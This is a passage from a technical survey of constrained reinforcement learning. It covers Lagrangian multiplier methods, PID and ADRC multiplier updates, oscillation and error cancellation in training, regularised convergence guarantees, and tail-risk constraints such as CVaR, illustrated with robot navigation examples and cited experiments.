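λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0

Either the optimal policy uses up the whole budget, or λ* is zero and the budget makes no difference. Because the duality gap is zero, D(λ*) equals P*, so the Lagrangian of the best feasible policy can't exceed its return, and the penalty term must be zero. In the example, the penalty term is 0.2 × 25 = 5 for always taking the short route and 0.2 × (−25) = −5 for always taking the detour. Only an even mixture of the two makes it zero, but ordinary RL with a fixed λ does not check whether the policy it finds meets this condition.

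Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability one third, all of Alice's strategies have the same expected winnings, including always playing rock. Alice therefore can't work out her own best strategy from Bob's. She should randomise too, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy and beat her. In constrained RL, λ corresponds to Bob's strategy, and the agent needs a policy that would still do well if λ could change in response.

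### The monitoring example

Two years after the zero-gap proof, the same four researchers published a worst-case example of the problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). An agent moves between a base, R0, and two regions, R1 and R2. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise be at the base as much as possible.

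The solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every state. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, which meets both requirements and leaves as much time as possible for the base.

These requirements are minimums, so the multipliers act as bonuses for time in a region instead of penalties for time in a hazard zone. Apart from a constant that is the same for every policy, a step at the base earns 1, a step in R1 earns λ₁ and a step in R2 earns λ₂. The table shows what an agent does if it maximises this weighted reward.

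| Multipliers | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base every second step | The regions get half the time between them but need two thirds |
| One above 1 and larger than the other | Stay in that region for good | The other region gets no time |
| One equal to 1, the other below | Any movement between the base and the region with λ = 1 | The other region gets no time |
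| Equal and above 1 | Stay for good in one region | The other region gets no time in that run |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything at all | Every policy ties |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't discuss the case of equal multipliers above 1. An agent that leaves the base for a region chosen by coin toss, and then stays there, spends half its time in each region on average. It meets both requirements in expectation, but in every run it neglects one region completely and never returns to the base.

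The right multipliers are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Each step then earns 1 wherever the agent is, and subtracting the constant 2/3 leaves D* = 1/3. This equals the best achievable share of time at the base, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem states. But the multipliers don't determine which policy to follow, since an agent that never visits R2 scores as well as the optimal one. Choosing the right policy from those that tie is as hard as the original problem.

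This also limits what the 2019 paper established about algorithms. Its abstract claims convergence to the optimal solution, but the convergence theorem bounds only the distance between D(λ) and P*, not the cost of the policy that training has reached.

### Whether the example is contrived

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that ties of some kind are widespread, even if a designer could avoid a tie among all policies by changing the numbers slightly. With λ fixed at λ*, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian. If only a randomised policy can solve the constrained problem, that policy also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, so the two must tie.

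With finitely many states and actions, a constrained problem almost always needs a randomised policy if the budget lowers the best achievable return. By complementary slackness, an optimal policy's cost must then equal the budget exactly. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, each with its own cost, so a budget chosen in advance, such as 25, would match one of those costs only by luck.

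The argument is weaker for robots with continuous actions, which can adjust how far they cut across the corner of a hazard zone until the cost is exactly 25. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a zero duality gap for deterministic policies in such settings without relying on occupancy measures. Whether λ* then singles out the right policy depends on the curve of best return against budget. If the curve bends at the budget, d, the line of slope λ* touches it only there, so every policy that is best at λ* has a cost of exactly d. If the curve is straight there, policies with a range of costs tie for best at λ*.

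Real tasks may well fall between these cases. In Spoor and colleagues' navigation tasks, the "best" fixed multipliers sometimes led to costs far from the budget. Nearly straight curves or training noise could each explain part of the difference.

A fixed λ does work well in some cases. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReLOAD* that if the limit is close to the highest or lowest value any policy can reach, one objective dominates and the ordinary solution is nearly right. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, instead break the ties by adding a small bonus for randomness. This leaves only one best policy for each λ and helps them prove guarantees for the final policy. In the monitoring example, such a bonus would favour an even choice in every state, which is the optimal policy.

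Designers may not want a randomised policy. Szepesvári notes that randomisation is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect decisions to be explainable and reproducible. But requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce the return, and even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems.

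### Keeping λ running during use

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by giving up the search for a single optimal policy. They make λ part of the state, so that the agent sees it alongside its surroundings, and they keep updating it after training. The method has two phases:

1. **Training.** Sample many values of λ and train one policy to maximise the weighted reward for each of them. The usual update of λ plays no part in this phase.
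2. **Use.** Start with λ = 0 and run the policy for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch. Measure how far the agent fell short of each requirement or exceeded it, update λ in the usual way, and continue with the new value.

One test of this method used the monitoring example, with epochs of 10 steps and a learning rate of 0.5. An epoch with no time in R1 raises λ₁ by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and an epoch spent entirely in R1 lowers it by 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.33. λ₁ therefore tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the required time in R1. Two epochs away balance one epoch there, so the agent spends the required third of its time in R1. In the test, the agent's behaviour in R1 switched between always leaving and always staying as λ₁ crossed 1. Neither behaviour solves the problem alone, but the average over all epochs came to one third.

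An ordinary primal-dual method also switches back and forth on this problem, but it has to relearn its behaviour each time. In the reported run, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 epochs, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. During the delay, the agent kept falling short of the requirement. The comparison isn't exact, because the primal-dual run used a much smaller learning rate for λ.

Their theorem assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and epochs whose averages are unbiased estimates of the policy's long-run averages. An appendix relaxes the last assumption for sufficiently long epochs. The theorem then guarantees two things if λ keeps running and the policy is truly the best one for each λ:

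- With probability one, the long-run average along the agent's actual path meets every requirement.
- The expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the learning rate of λ and B is the most by which a single step can miss or exceed a requirement.

The theorem's guarantee is in one respect stronger than the original constraint, which limits only an average over many possible runs. An agent that tosses a coin once and then neglects a region forever would satisfy that constraint but not the guarantee.

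The theorem does not guarantee that the policy at any given epoch is nearly optimal, or even feasible. In the two-route example, the agent would switch routes each time λ crossed 0.2, so its cost would alternate between 50 and 0. Stopping at the wrong epoch would leave a policy whose cost is always 50.

The guarantee also applies to the long-run average. Because λ is a running total that starts at zero, the average shortfall after K epochs is at most λ/(ηK). With λ near 1 and η at 0.5, this bound is about 0.02 after 100 epochs and 0.002 after 1,000. A smaller η brings the reward closer to the optimum but lets the shortfall last longer.

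In a larger test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a 10-by-10 area. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. But the task had no other reward, and the requirements took up only half the agent's time, so there was little conflict to resolve. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to groups of agents. Its experiments keep the learning rate fixed, so the multipliers stay near their optimal values but are not guaranteed to converge to them.

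Updating λ after training requires the system to keep measuring its costs. This is easy in a simulator, where the location of every hazard zone is available, but a real robot would need sensors that detect each unsafe step. The correction also comes only after the agent has incurred the cost. The theorem doesn't cover standard PPO-Lagrangian, because its policy doesn't take λ as an input and λ is no longer updated once the policy is frozen.

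## Constraints met on average but not by the final policy

Designers usually freeze the policy, and then only the saved policy's cost matters. If training swings between safe and unsafe policies, the average cost across them can meet the budget while the saved policy exceeds it.

### Why the cost swings

λ rises in every round in which the cost is over the budget, so it is still rising while the cost comes down. It peaks just as the cost reaches the budget. By then the penalty is heavier than it needs to be, and the cost keeps falling. λ then falls too, but it reaches its lowest point only when the cost has climbed back to the budget. The penalty is now too light, and the cost overshoots again.

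Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The standard update of λ is an *integral controller*, which sets its output from the accumulated error. The output of a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error. They saw this lag when they trained Safety Gym's four-legged robot to press buttons with a cost budget of 200, and the cost and λ oscillated throughout training. With the standard update, the cost overshot or oscillated in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

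They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats the parameters x of a learning system as a moving object. If x follows the gradient of the Lagrangian while λ accumulates the excess g(x), then

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g(x) = 0

Each dot denotes a rate of change, α is the learning rate of λ, and ∇g(x) is the direction in which the excess grows fastest. The same kind of equation describes a weight on a spring, with the last term pulling x back towards the budget and Aẋ acting as friction. The friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint, because the matrix A consists of their second derivatives.

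This helps explain why constrained RL is prone to swings. Return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so their second derivatives are zero and nothing damps the swings. A neural-network policy is not linear in its weights, so there may be some damping, but it isn't guaranteed.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Engineers usually steady an integral controller by adding two terms, which gives a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Stooke and colleagues apply the same remedy to λ. After each round they compute

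- Δ = J_C − d, the current excess
- I = max(0, previous I + Δ), the accumulated excess
- ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C), the rise in cost since the last round

and then set

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The *integral* term, K_I I, gives the standard update when K_P and K_D are zero. It has to stay because no other term can hold λ above zero once the cost has settled at the budget.

The *proportional* term, K_P Δ, responds to the present excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. In the equation above, it adds to A a matrix that can only increase the friction.

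The *derivative* term, K_D ∂, raises the penalty when the cost is rising, even if the cost is under budget. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't slow the decrease. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control can be unstable.

Suppose the budget is 25, K_P is 0.05, K_I is 0.035, K_D is 0.02, and the integral term stands at 1. The cost then rises from 30 to 40. The integral term becomes 1.525, the proportional term is 0.75 and the derivative term is 0.2, so λ is 2.475. In the next round the cost drops to 20. The integral term becomes 1.35, the proportional term −0.25 and the derivative term 0, so λ falls to 1.1. The standard update would have lowered λ only from 1.525 to 1.35.

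Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on Safety Gym. In the button task, a proportional term damped the oscillations at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. They also varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on the four-legged robot's hardest Goal task. With the integral term alone, raising K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they vanished, but it also lowered the return. Individual rounds in the button task suggest why the return fell. With a high K_I, noise in the measured cost made the penalty swing between extremes, which left the agent little chance to learn the task. With a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn from the reward in every round.

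To compare whole training runs, they added up how far each round went over budget, without subtracting anything for rounds under it. By this measure, the proportional term helped in all four environments they studied closely, over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot in the button task.

These results show that the swings can be damped, but they don't guarantee that the final policy will meet the constraint. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work, and the PID rule has three gains to choose instead of one. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, and it exceeded the budget more often than the standard update did.

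### Estimating what disturbs the cost

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID gains tuned for one task rarely suit another. They instead base their method on Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC), which estimates whatever is pushing a system off course and cancels it. Here the disturbance is everything other than λ that changes the cost, including noise and the policy's learning.

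The method also replaces the fixed budget with a moving target, r, which starts at the policy's initial cost and descends smoothly to d. If training starts at a cost of 60 and the budget is 25, λ doesn't have to remove the whole excess of 35 at once. The method thus tolerates some early violations in order to avoid a violent correction. The full rule is

λ = max(0, (k_p + ωk_d)(J_C − r) + (k_d + ω)(J̇_C − ṙ) + ωk_p ∫(J_C − r)dt − r̈)

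Apart from the last term, this is a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target. The parameter ω sets how fast the disturbance estimate adapts. The algorithm adjusts ω from recent costs, so the designer doesn't tune it by hand.

Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with the standard and PID updates in OmniSafe. They used three robots (Car, Racecar and Ant), four tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle), four underlying RL algorithms and five random seeds, with a cost budget of 25. The table gives their main results for PPO. The percentages are the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeded the budget. This is a stricter test than the constraint, which limits only the average cost.

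| Task | Standard update | PID | ADRC | Average cost in training, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 34.2 |
| Car, Circle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 18.9 |
| Racecar, Goal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 30.1 |
| Racecar, Push | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 29.4 |

The paper's headline result is that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74%. That figure matches one comparison on Racecar's Goal task, with k_p at a tenth of its default value, where ADRC's violation rate was 20.4% and PID's was 79.3%. In the table, ADRC's rate is between 33% and 60% lower than PID's. These improvements are large, but the average cost during training still exceeded the budget in three of the four tasks. On Car's Button task with two other RL algorithms, DDPG and TD3, all three rules exceeded the budget in at least 98% of episodes.

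Zhang and colleagues also tested finished policies on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit. All of the policies had an average cost under 25, but those trained with ADRC went over 25 in 12% to 14% of episodes, and those trained with PID in 28% to 38%.

Their stability proof concerns a simplified model of how the cost responds to λ. They state that it doesn't prove that the policy converges or that individual episodes are safe.

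### Errors that cancel

Researchers had proved that primal-dual methods converge, but the policies in these experiments kept swinging. These findings are compatible because most of the proofs concern totals across episodes, where excessive caution in one episode offsets a violation in another. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *error cancellation* for this, following a 2020 paper by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta.

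The totals are called *regrets*. Suppose an algorithm runs policy π₁ in the first episode, π₂ in the second and so on, up to episode K, and let π* be the best feasible policy. The *weak regrets* add up signed errors:

- for return: the sum over k of [ J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k) ]
- for the constraint: the sum over k of [ J_C(π_k) − d ]

The *strong regrets* count only the positive part of each error:

- for return: the sum over k of max(0, J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k))
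- for the constraint: the sum over k of max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

With several constraints, the regret is that of the worst one.

Müller and colleagues point out that an algorithm can be unsafe in every second episode and still have zero weak regret. In the two-route example, the best feasible policy has a return of 25 and a cost of 25. An algorithm that alternates between the routes exceeds the budget by 25 in one episode, with a return 5 above the optimum, and stays 25 under budget in the next, with a return 5 below the optimum. After 1,000 episodes, both weak regrets are zero, but the strong regret is 12,500 for the constraint and 2,500 for return. Both strong regrets will grow for as long as the algorithm runs.

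A useful bound on regret is *sublinear*, meaning that the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so the average error per episode shrinks towards zero. Previously, efficient primal-dual methods had such a bound, of roughly √K, only for the weak regret and not for the strong regret.

Dividing the weak constraint regret by K gives the excess averaged over all the policies seen in training. This is also the expected excess of a *mixture policy*, which picks one of those policies at random and follows it for the whole run. Lu and colleagues object that deploying the mixture requires storing every policy from training. The guarantee would also hold only in expectation over the random choice. If a factory drew one policy for each of its robots from the alternating run, about half the robots would take the short route every time.

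Sometimes the average can be turned into a single policy. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) average the occupancy measures from training, which record how often each state and action occurs, and recover a policy from the result. They also train with a slightly stricter constraint than the real one, and prove that the recovered policy then has no violation in expectation. Their method needs finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that can be queried from any state. It does not directly apply to a robot whose neural-network policy takes camera images as input, because there is no table of visits to average.

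Müller and colleagues tested whether cancellation happens in practice, using small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward conflict with the constraint because the agent could otherwise meet it easily. The standard method had the better weak regret, but its policies kept breaking the constraint throughout the experiment.

A higher learning rate made these oscillations faster but no smaller, whereas raising K_I, the learning rate for λ, shrank them in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the standard method in Müller and colleagues' paper uses the same learning rate for the policy and λ, so raising it speeds up both, while Stooke and colleagues changed only the rate for λ. Their neural networks may also have damped the oscillations somewhat. Whatever the reason, tuning the learning rate does not reliably remove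 the oscillations.

### How regularisation makes the final policy settle

The theoretical remedy is to supply the missing curvature. Ding and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ[ H(π) + ½λ² ]

H(π) is the policy's *entropy*, which is higher when the policy chooses actions more randomly. The small positive number τ sets the strength of both terms. The policy still maximises the whole expression, and λ still minimises it.

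The entropy term stops the policy from jumping between extremes. In the two-route example with τ = 1, the best policy for a given λ takes the short route with probability 1/(1 + e^(50λ − 10)). That probability is about 62% at λ = 0.19, 50% at λ = 0.2 and 38% at λ = 0.21. Without the entropy term, the best policy switches from always taking the short route to never taking it as λ passes 0.2.

The ½λ² term changes the update of λ to

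λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)

with λ kept between zero and a fixed maximum. The standard update remembers every past violation in full until later rounds cancel it. Here a small fraction of λ fades in each round, so old violations gradually lose their influence. Together the two terms draw the policy and λ towards a single resting point, where the standard method would circle.

Training settles slightly above the cost limit because λ stops moving only when J_C − d equals τλ. In the example with τ = 1, it settles at a cost of about 25.2 instead of 25. A smaller τ brings the resting point closer to the true solution but weakens the damping, so training takes longer. The designer can instead tighten the constraint by a little more than the expected error. Ding and colleagues prove that, with a suitable margin, the final policy then meets the original constraint and is still nearly optimal.

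### What the proofs assume

The table compares guarantees for the final policy. This policy may fall short of the best return or exceed the budget by at most the error ε. The last column shows how much more work the bound requires when ε is halved, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Result | Constraints | Type of problem | Steps needed | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One | Discounted | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
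| Müller and colleagues | Any number | Episodes of fixed length | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, λ updated after nearly solving for the policy | Any number | Discounted | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per update of λ | Any number | Discounted | 1/ε³·⁵ | About 11 times |

All four results assume finitely many states and actions, a policy strictly under the budget, and exact values for the return and cost of each policy. In practice, exact values require a known model of the environment.

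Ding and colleagues expected their theory to extend readily to several constraints. Müller and colleagues found that the extension required a new argument that allows λ a much larger range than usual, which contributes to their slow rate.

Ding and colleagues also analyse an *optimistic* method, which takes a trial step for the policy and λ, then uses the gradients at the trial point for the real step. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per round, far faster than any rate in the table. But the proof assumes that training can start in every state and that any two optimal policies visit a given state equally often. The constant factor also depends on the problem and could be very close to 1, in which case the error would shrink slowly.

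Lu and colleagues start from *dual descent*, in which the agent nearly solves the entropy-regularised problem for the current λ before λ changes. This gives the 1/ε² rate, but solving an RL problem for each change of λ takes a lot of computation. They then show that the agent needs only a few policy updates each time, because λ changes so little that the previous policy is a good starting point. With n policy updates per update of λ, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ⁿ, which is 3.5 for one update and 2.75 for two. This result requires a nearly optimal policy for the initial λ. Without one, the exponent for a single update is 5. Training ends with another round of policy optimisation at a fixed λ, which works here because the entropy term breaks ties like those in the monitoring example.

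Müller and colleagues go furthest in dropping the assumption that the model is known. Their second theorem bounds both strong regrets by a constant times K^0.93 for an agent that has to learn how its environment works. This was the first sublinear bound on strong regret for an efficient primal-dual method. It implies that, for any fixed tolerance, the share of episodes that break the constraint by more than that tolerance shrinks to zero as K grows. Some violations are unavoidable in this setting, because an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

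However, the bound on the average violation per episode falls only as K^−0.07, so halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. Müller and colleagues regard their bound as too pessimistic, and their algorithm did better in simulation. They chose the settings for those simulations by experiment, because the theorem's settings needed very many episodes to show a benefit.

### Shipping one saved policy

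None of these theorems covers a neural-network policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian. Such a policy acts on continuous states, PPO-Lagrangian estimates returns and costs from a few noisy episodes, and its standard update of λ has no fading term. Ding and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, extend their results to large state spaces, but only for policies whose action preferences are weighted sums of fixed features. The features must also be very accurate. The 1/ε³·⁵ rate requires an approximation error of at most order ε⁴, or about 0.0001 when ε is 0.1. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks and general function approximation to future work.

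The experiments that accompany the theory are small too. In one by Ding and colleagues, an unregularised primal-dual method oscillated, so its final policy violated the constraint, while their regularised and optimistic methods both met it. A PID method also met the constraint but had a much lower return. All four methods used the same step size, so the lower return may partly reflect poor tuning of the PID rule.

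In Spoor and colleagues' deep RL tests, the standard update's final policies were at most slightly over the budget on average, which is more reassuring than the theory alone would suggest. But individual runs could differ widely, and averaging over runs can hide oscillation just as averaging over episodes does. If half the runs end at a peak and half at a trough, their mean may equal the budget.

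Someone who ships a single policy can avoid much of this uncertainty by freezing it and measuring its cost on new episodes. This requires many more episodes than training uses for each update of λ. If the cost of individual episodes has a standard deviation of 30, an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 6.7, so a policy with a true expected cost of 35 could appear to meet a budget of 25. Averaging over 900 episodes reduces the standard error to 1.

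Saving policies from several rounds and keeping the best one also helps, since it avoids accidentally stopping when the cost is at a peak. But the policy with the lowest measured cost was probably lucky in its episodes, so its cost needs to be measured again on new ones. If it passes, the designer has good evidence that this policy keeps its expected cost within the budget in the training environment, whether or not the algorithm ever converged.

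## Expected cost and rare catastrophes

A frozen policy can keep its expected cost within the budget and still have a few catastrophic episodes. In the previous section, averaging hid differences between the policies seen in training. Averaging over the episodes of one policy, or over the prompts given to a language model, can hide differences just as large.

### Two policies with the same average

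Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step a robot spends in a hazard zone has a cost of 1, all other steps have a cost of 0, and the budget is 25 per episode. Under policy A, the robot spends 20 steps in a hazard zone in every episode. Under policy B, it avoids hazard zones entirely in 98% of episodes but spends all 1,000 steps inside one in the other 2%.

Both policies have an expected cost of 20, which is 5 under the budget, so the penalty term adds 5λ to the Lagrangian of each. If they have the same return, they tie at every value of λ. If B's return is slightly higher, the Lagrangian method ranks B higher. Updating λ doesn't help because the update depends only on the mean cost (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*).

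Training estimates the mean cost from a few episodes, so λ is noisier under B than under A. In a round of 20 episodes, B has a 67% chance of no bad episode. The measured cost is then 0, and with a learning rate of 0.035, λ falls by 0.875. If the round has one bad episode, the measured cost is 50 and λ rises by 0.875. But the average update is the same for A and B as long as λ stays above zero.

A limit on the expected cost J_C restricts how often bad episodes happen. Costs can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality the share of episodes with a cost of x or more is at most J_C/x. With a budget of 25, at most one episode in 40 can be unsafe from start to finish, at a total cost of 1,000.

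### Four stronger constraints

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares several ways to state a safety requirement. Below, C is the total cost of a single episode.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation, for example P(C > d) ≤ δ. This probability is 0 for A and 2% for B, so only A passes if δ is 1%. But the result depends on what counts as a violation. One version in the survey limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode. A enters one in every episode and B in only 2% of them, so B passes and A fails if δ is 5%. This ranking is right if the first contact does all the damage, as with a live cable.

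*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst episodes. For the worst fraction α,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1

where q(u) is the smallest cost that at least a share u of episodes stay at or below. A tail-risk constraint requires CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. For the worst 10% of episodes, A's CVaR is 20. B's worst 10% consists of the 2% of episodes that cost 1,000 and another 8% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 0.02 × 1,000/0.1 = 200, eight times the budget.

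*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also writes CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above q(1 − α). The two formulas agree for smooth distributions but not for B. For B, q(0.9) is 0, so the second formula averages the costs of all episodes and gives 20.

A *per-state constraint* requires every state that the policy visits to be safe. Policies A and B both violate it. A weaker version limits the expected cost of each step. If A's unsafe steps are equally likely to occur anywhere in the episode, each step has an expected cost of 0.02 under both policies, so the weaker version can't distinguish them.

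A *per-episode constraint* requires P(C ≤ d) = 1. A passes, and B fails for any budget below 1,000.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | Passes (20) | Passes (20) |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 25 | Passes (0%) | Fails (2%) |
| At most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step | Fails (100%) | Passes (2%) |
| Worst 10% of episodes average at most 25 | Passes (20) | Fails (200) |
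| No unsafe state, ever | Fails | Fails |
| No episode costs more than 25 | Passes | Fails |

A tight enough budget for expected cost implies some of the stronger limits. If the expected cost is 2.5, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most 25, because they can't contribute more than the whole mean. The probability of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain one. Such a budget is often much stricter than necessary. B meets the 5% limit with an expected cost of 20, 400 times that budget. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually lower the reward.

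### Harms late in an episode

Discounting can weaken the constraint further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is safe for 500 steps and then spends the remaining 500 in a hazard zone has a discounted cost of 0.65, which is less than the cost of 1 for a single unsafe step at the start.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how discounting affects a chance constraint. Without discounting, holding the expected number of unsafe steps to δ keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ. If the designer discounts the costs and scales the budget to match, the bound becomes δ times the average of 1/γᵗ over the episode. For 1,000 steps, that factor is about 1.7 when γ is 0.999, so a 1% limit becomes 1.7%. When γ is 0.99, the factor is about 2,300, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The designer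 can restore the guarantee by tightening the budget by the same factor. Mestres and colleagues still discounted costs in their robot experiments because it improved training.

Using undiscounted cost totals to adjust λ only partly protects PPO-Lagrangian, because its cost critic still discounts future costs. If an action leads to an unsafe step 300 steps later, the critic gives that step's cost about 5% of the weight it would have without discounting.

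### Training against the tail

A chance constraint gives a sparse signal because each episode supplies only one yes-or-no result. This may be why learning tended to stall when Mestres and colleagues used one directly. Lagrangian methods therefore usually replace the chance constraint with a total over steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the average probability that a step is safe. Any policy that meets the chance constraint also meets this requirement, but the reverse isn't true. Under policy A, for example, 98% of steps are safe, yet every episode has an unsafe step. The designer has to add a margin to the requirement to recover the original guarantee.

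Lagrangian methods can use a second formula for CVaR, the minimum over all t of t + E[max(0, C − t)]/α. The t that gives this minimum is where the tail begins. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) updates the policy with λ and t fixed, then collects new data and updates λ and t with the policy fixed. Its constraint applies to the worst steps instead of the worst episodes. This suits a speed limit but can't distinguish A from B, because 2% of steps are unsafe under both.

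CVaR training also has few episodes to learn from, because it uses only the tail. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this makes it fragile, and instead bounds the tail using the mean m and standard deviation s of the cost C. Cantelli's inequality states that P(C ≥ m + k) ≤ s²/(s² + k²) for any distribution. For B, m is 20 and s is 140, so the bound is exactly 2% for a cost of 1,000 or more. For a cost of 25 or more it is over 99%, which makes it very cautious about small overshoots. Assuming a bell curve is riskier, because it would put the average of B's worst 1% of episodes at about 390, when the true figure is 1,000.

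An agent with a per-episode cost limit has to track how much cost it has incurred. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If the limit is five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy that depends only on the agent's location can't track the damage, so it can respect the limit only by always going right. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. *Saute RL* (2022) does the same and penalises the agent once the budget runs out. Its guarantee requires an infinite penalty, which training has to approximate with a finite one.

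Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of the cost distributions for policies trained with standard methods on Safety-Gymnasium. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst. The table shows some of their results for a cost budget of 25. SAC is an RL algorithm that, unlike PPO, reuses stored experience.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst 10% |
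|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Point, Goal | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Point, Goal | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | Point, Goal | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Point, Push | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Ant, velocity | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The CPO and Push results are real examples of policy B's problem, with the average cost within the budget and the tail costs far above it. Most of the other navigation policies exceeded the budget on average too. Short training may be one reason. Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps, far fewer than Spoor and colleagues, whose PPO-Lagrangian policies came close to the budget on Point's Goal task.

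Tetteh and Fleming also tried stricter methods in 38 further runs, including adjusting λ in response to the worst recent episodes and adding the remaining cost budget to the state. On Point's Goal task, none of the policies they tested brought the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes within 25. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but that average stayed above about 130. On the easier speed-limit tasks, training SAC-Lagrangian with a budget of 10 on HalfCheetah, or 5 on Hopper, gave policies with no cost even in their worst episodes, though these were single runs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often be safe and successful in the same episode. On the Button task, only 7% of their own method's episodes were both safe and successful.

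These tail estimates are rough. A 100-episode test of policy B would include no bad episodes 13% of the time, making B appear perfectly safe.

### A multiplier for every state

A per-state constraint applies separately to each state, so each state needs its own multiplier. A program could keep 100 multipliers in a table for a grid of 100 squares, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so researchers train a neural network that takes a state x and outputs a multiplier λ(x). The alternative is to add up the violations and use one multiplier for the total. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that using a single multiplier makes a policy too cautious in safe areas and not cautious enough near hazards.

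The constraint is F(x) ≤ 0, where F(x) is the discounted future cost from state x. The standard approach, dual ascent, changes the network's weights to raise λ(x) where F(x) exceeds 0. The multipliers lag behind the policy, as a single λ does, and the network makes the resulting swings worse. Raising λ(x) inside a hazard zone also raises it on the safe floor nearby, because all states share the same weights. Once the robot learns to avoid the zone, the training data contain fewer states from inside it. Later updates can then erase the penalty there, and the robot may drive back in.

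Their method, ALaM, changes both the policy's objective and the way the network learns. First, it adds a quadratic penalty. Where the constraint is active, the policy minimises

−return + λ(x)F(x) + (ρ/2)F(x)²

The marginal penalty on future cost is then λ + ρF. With λ = 1, ρ = 2 and F = 0.5, this penalty is 2 immediately, whereas under the standard method it would stay at 1 until λ increased. The extra term works much like the proportional term in the PID rule, and its curvature helps to damp the oscillations. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% whenever the average violation exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

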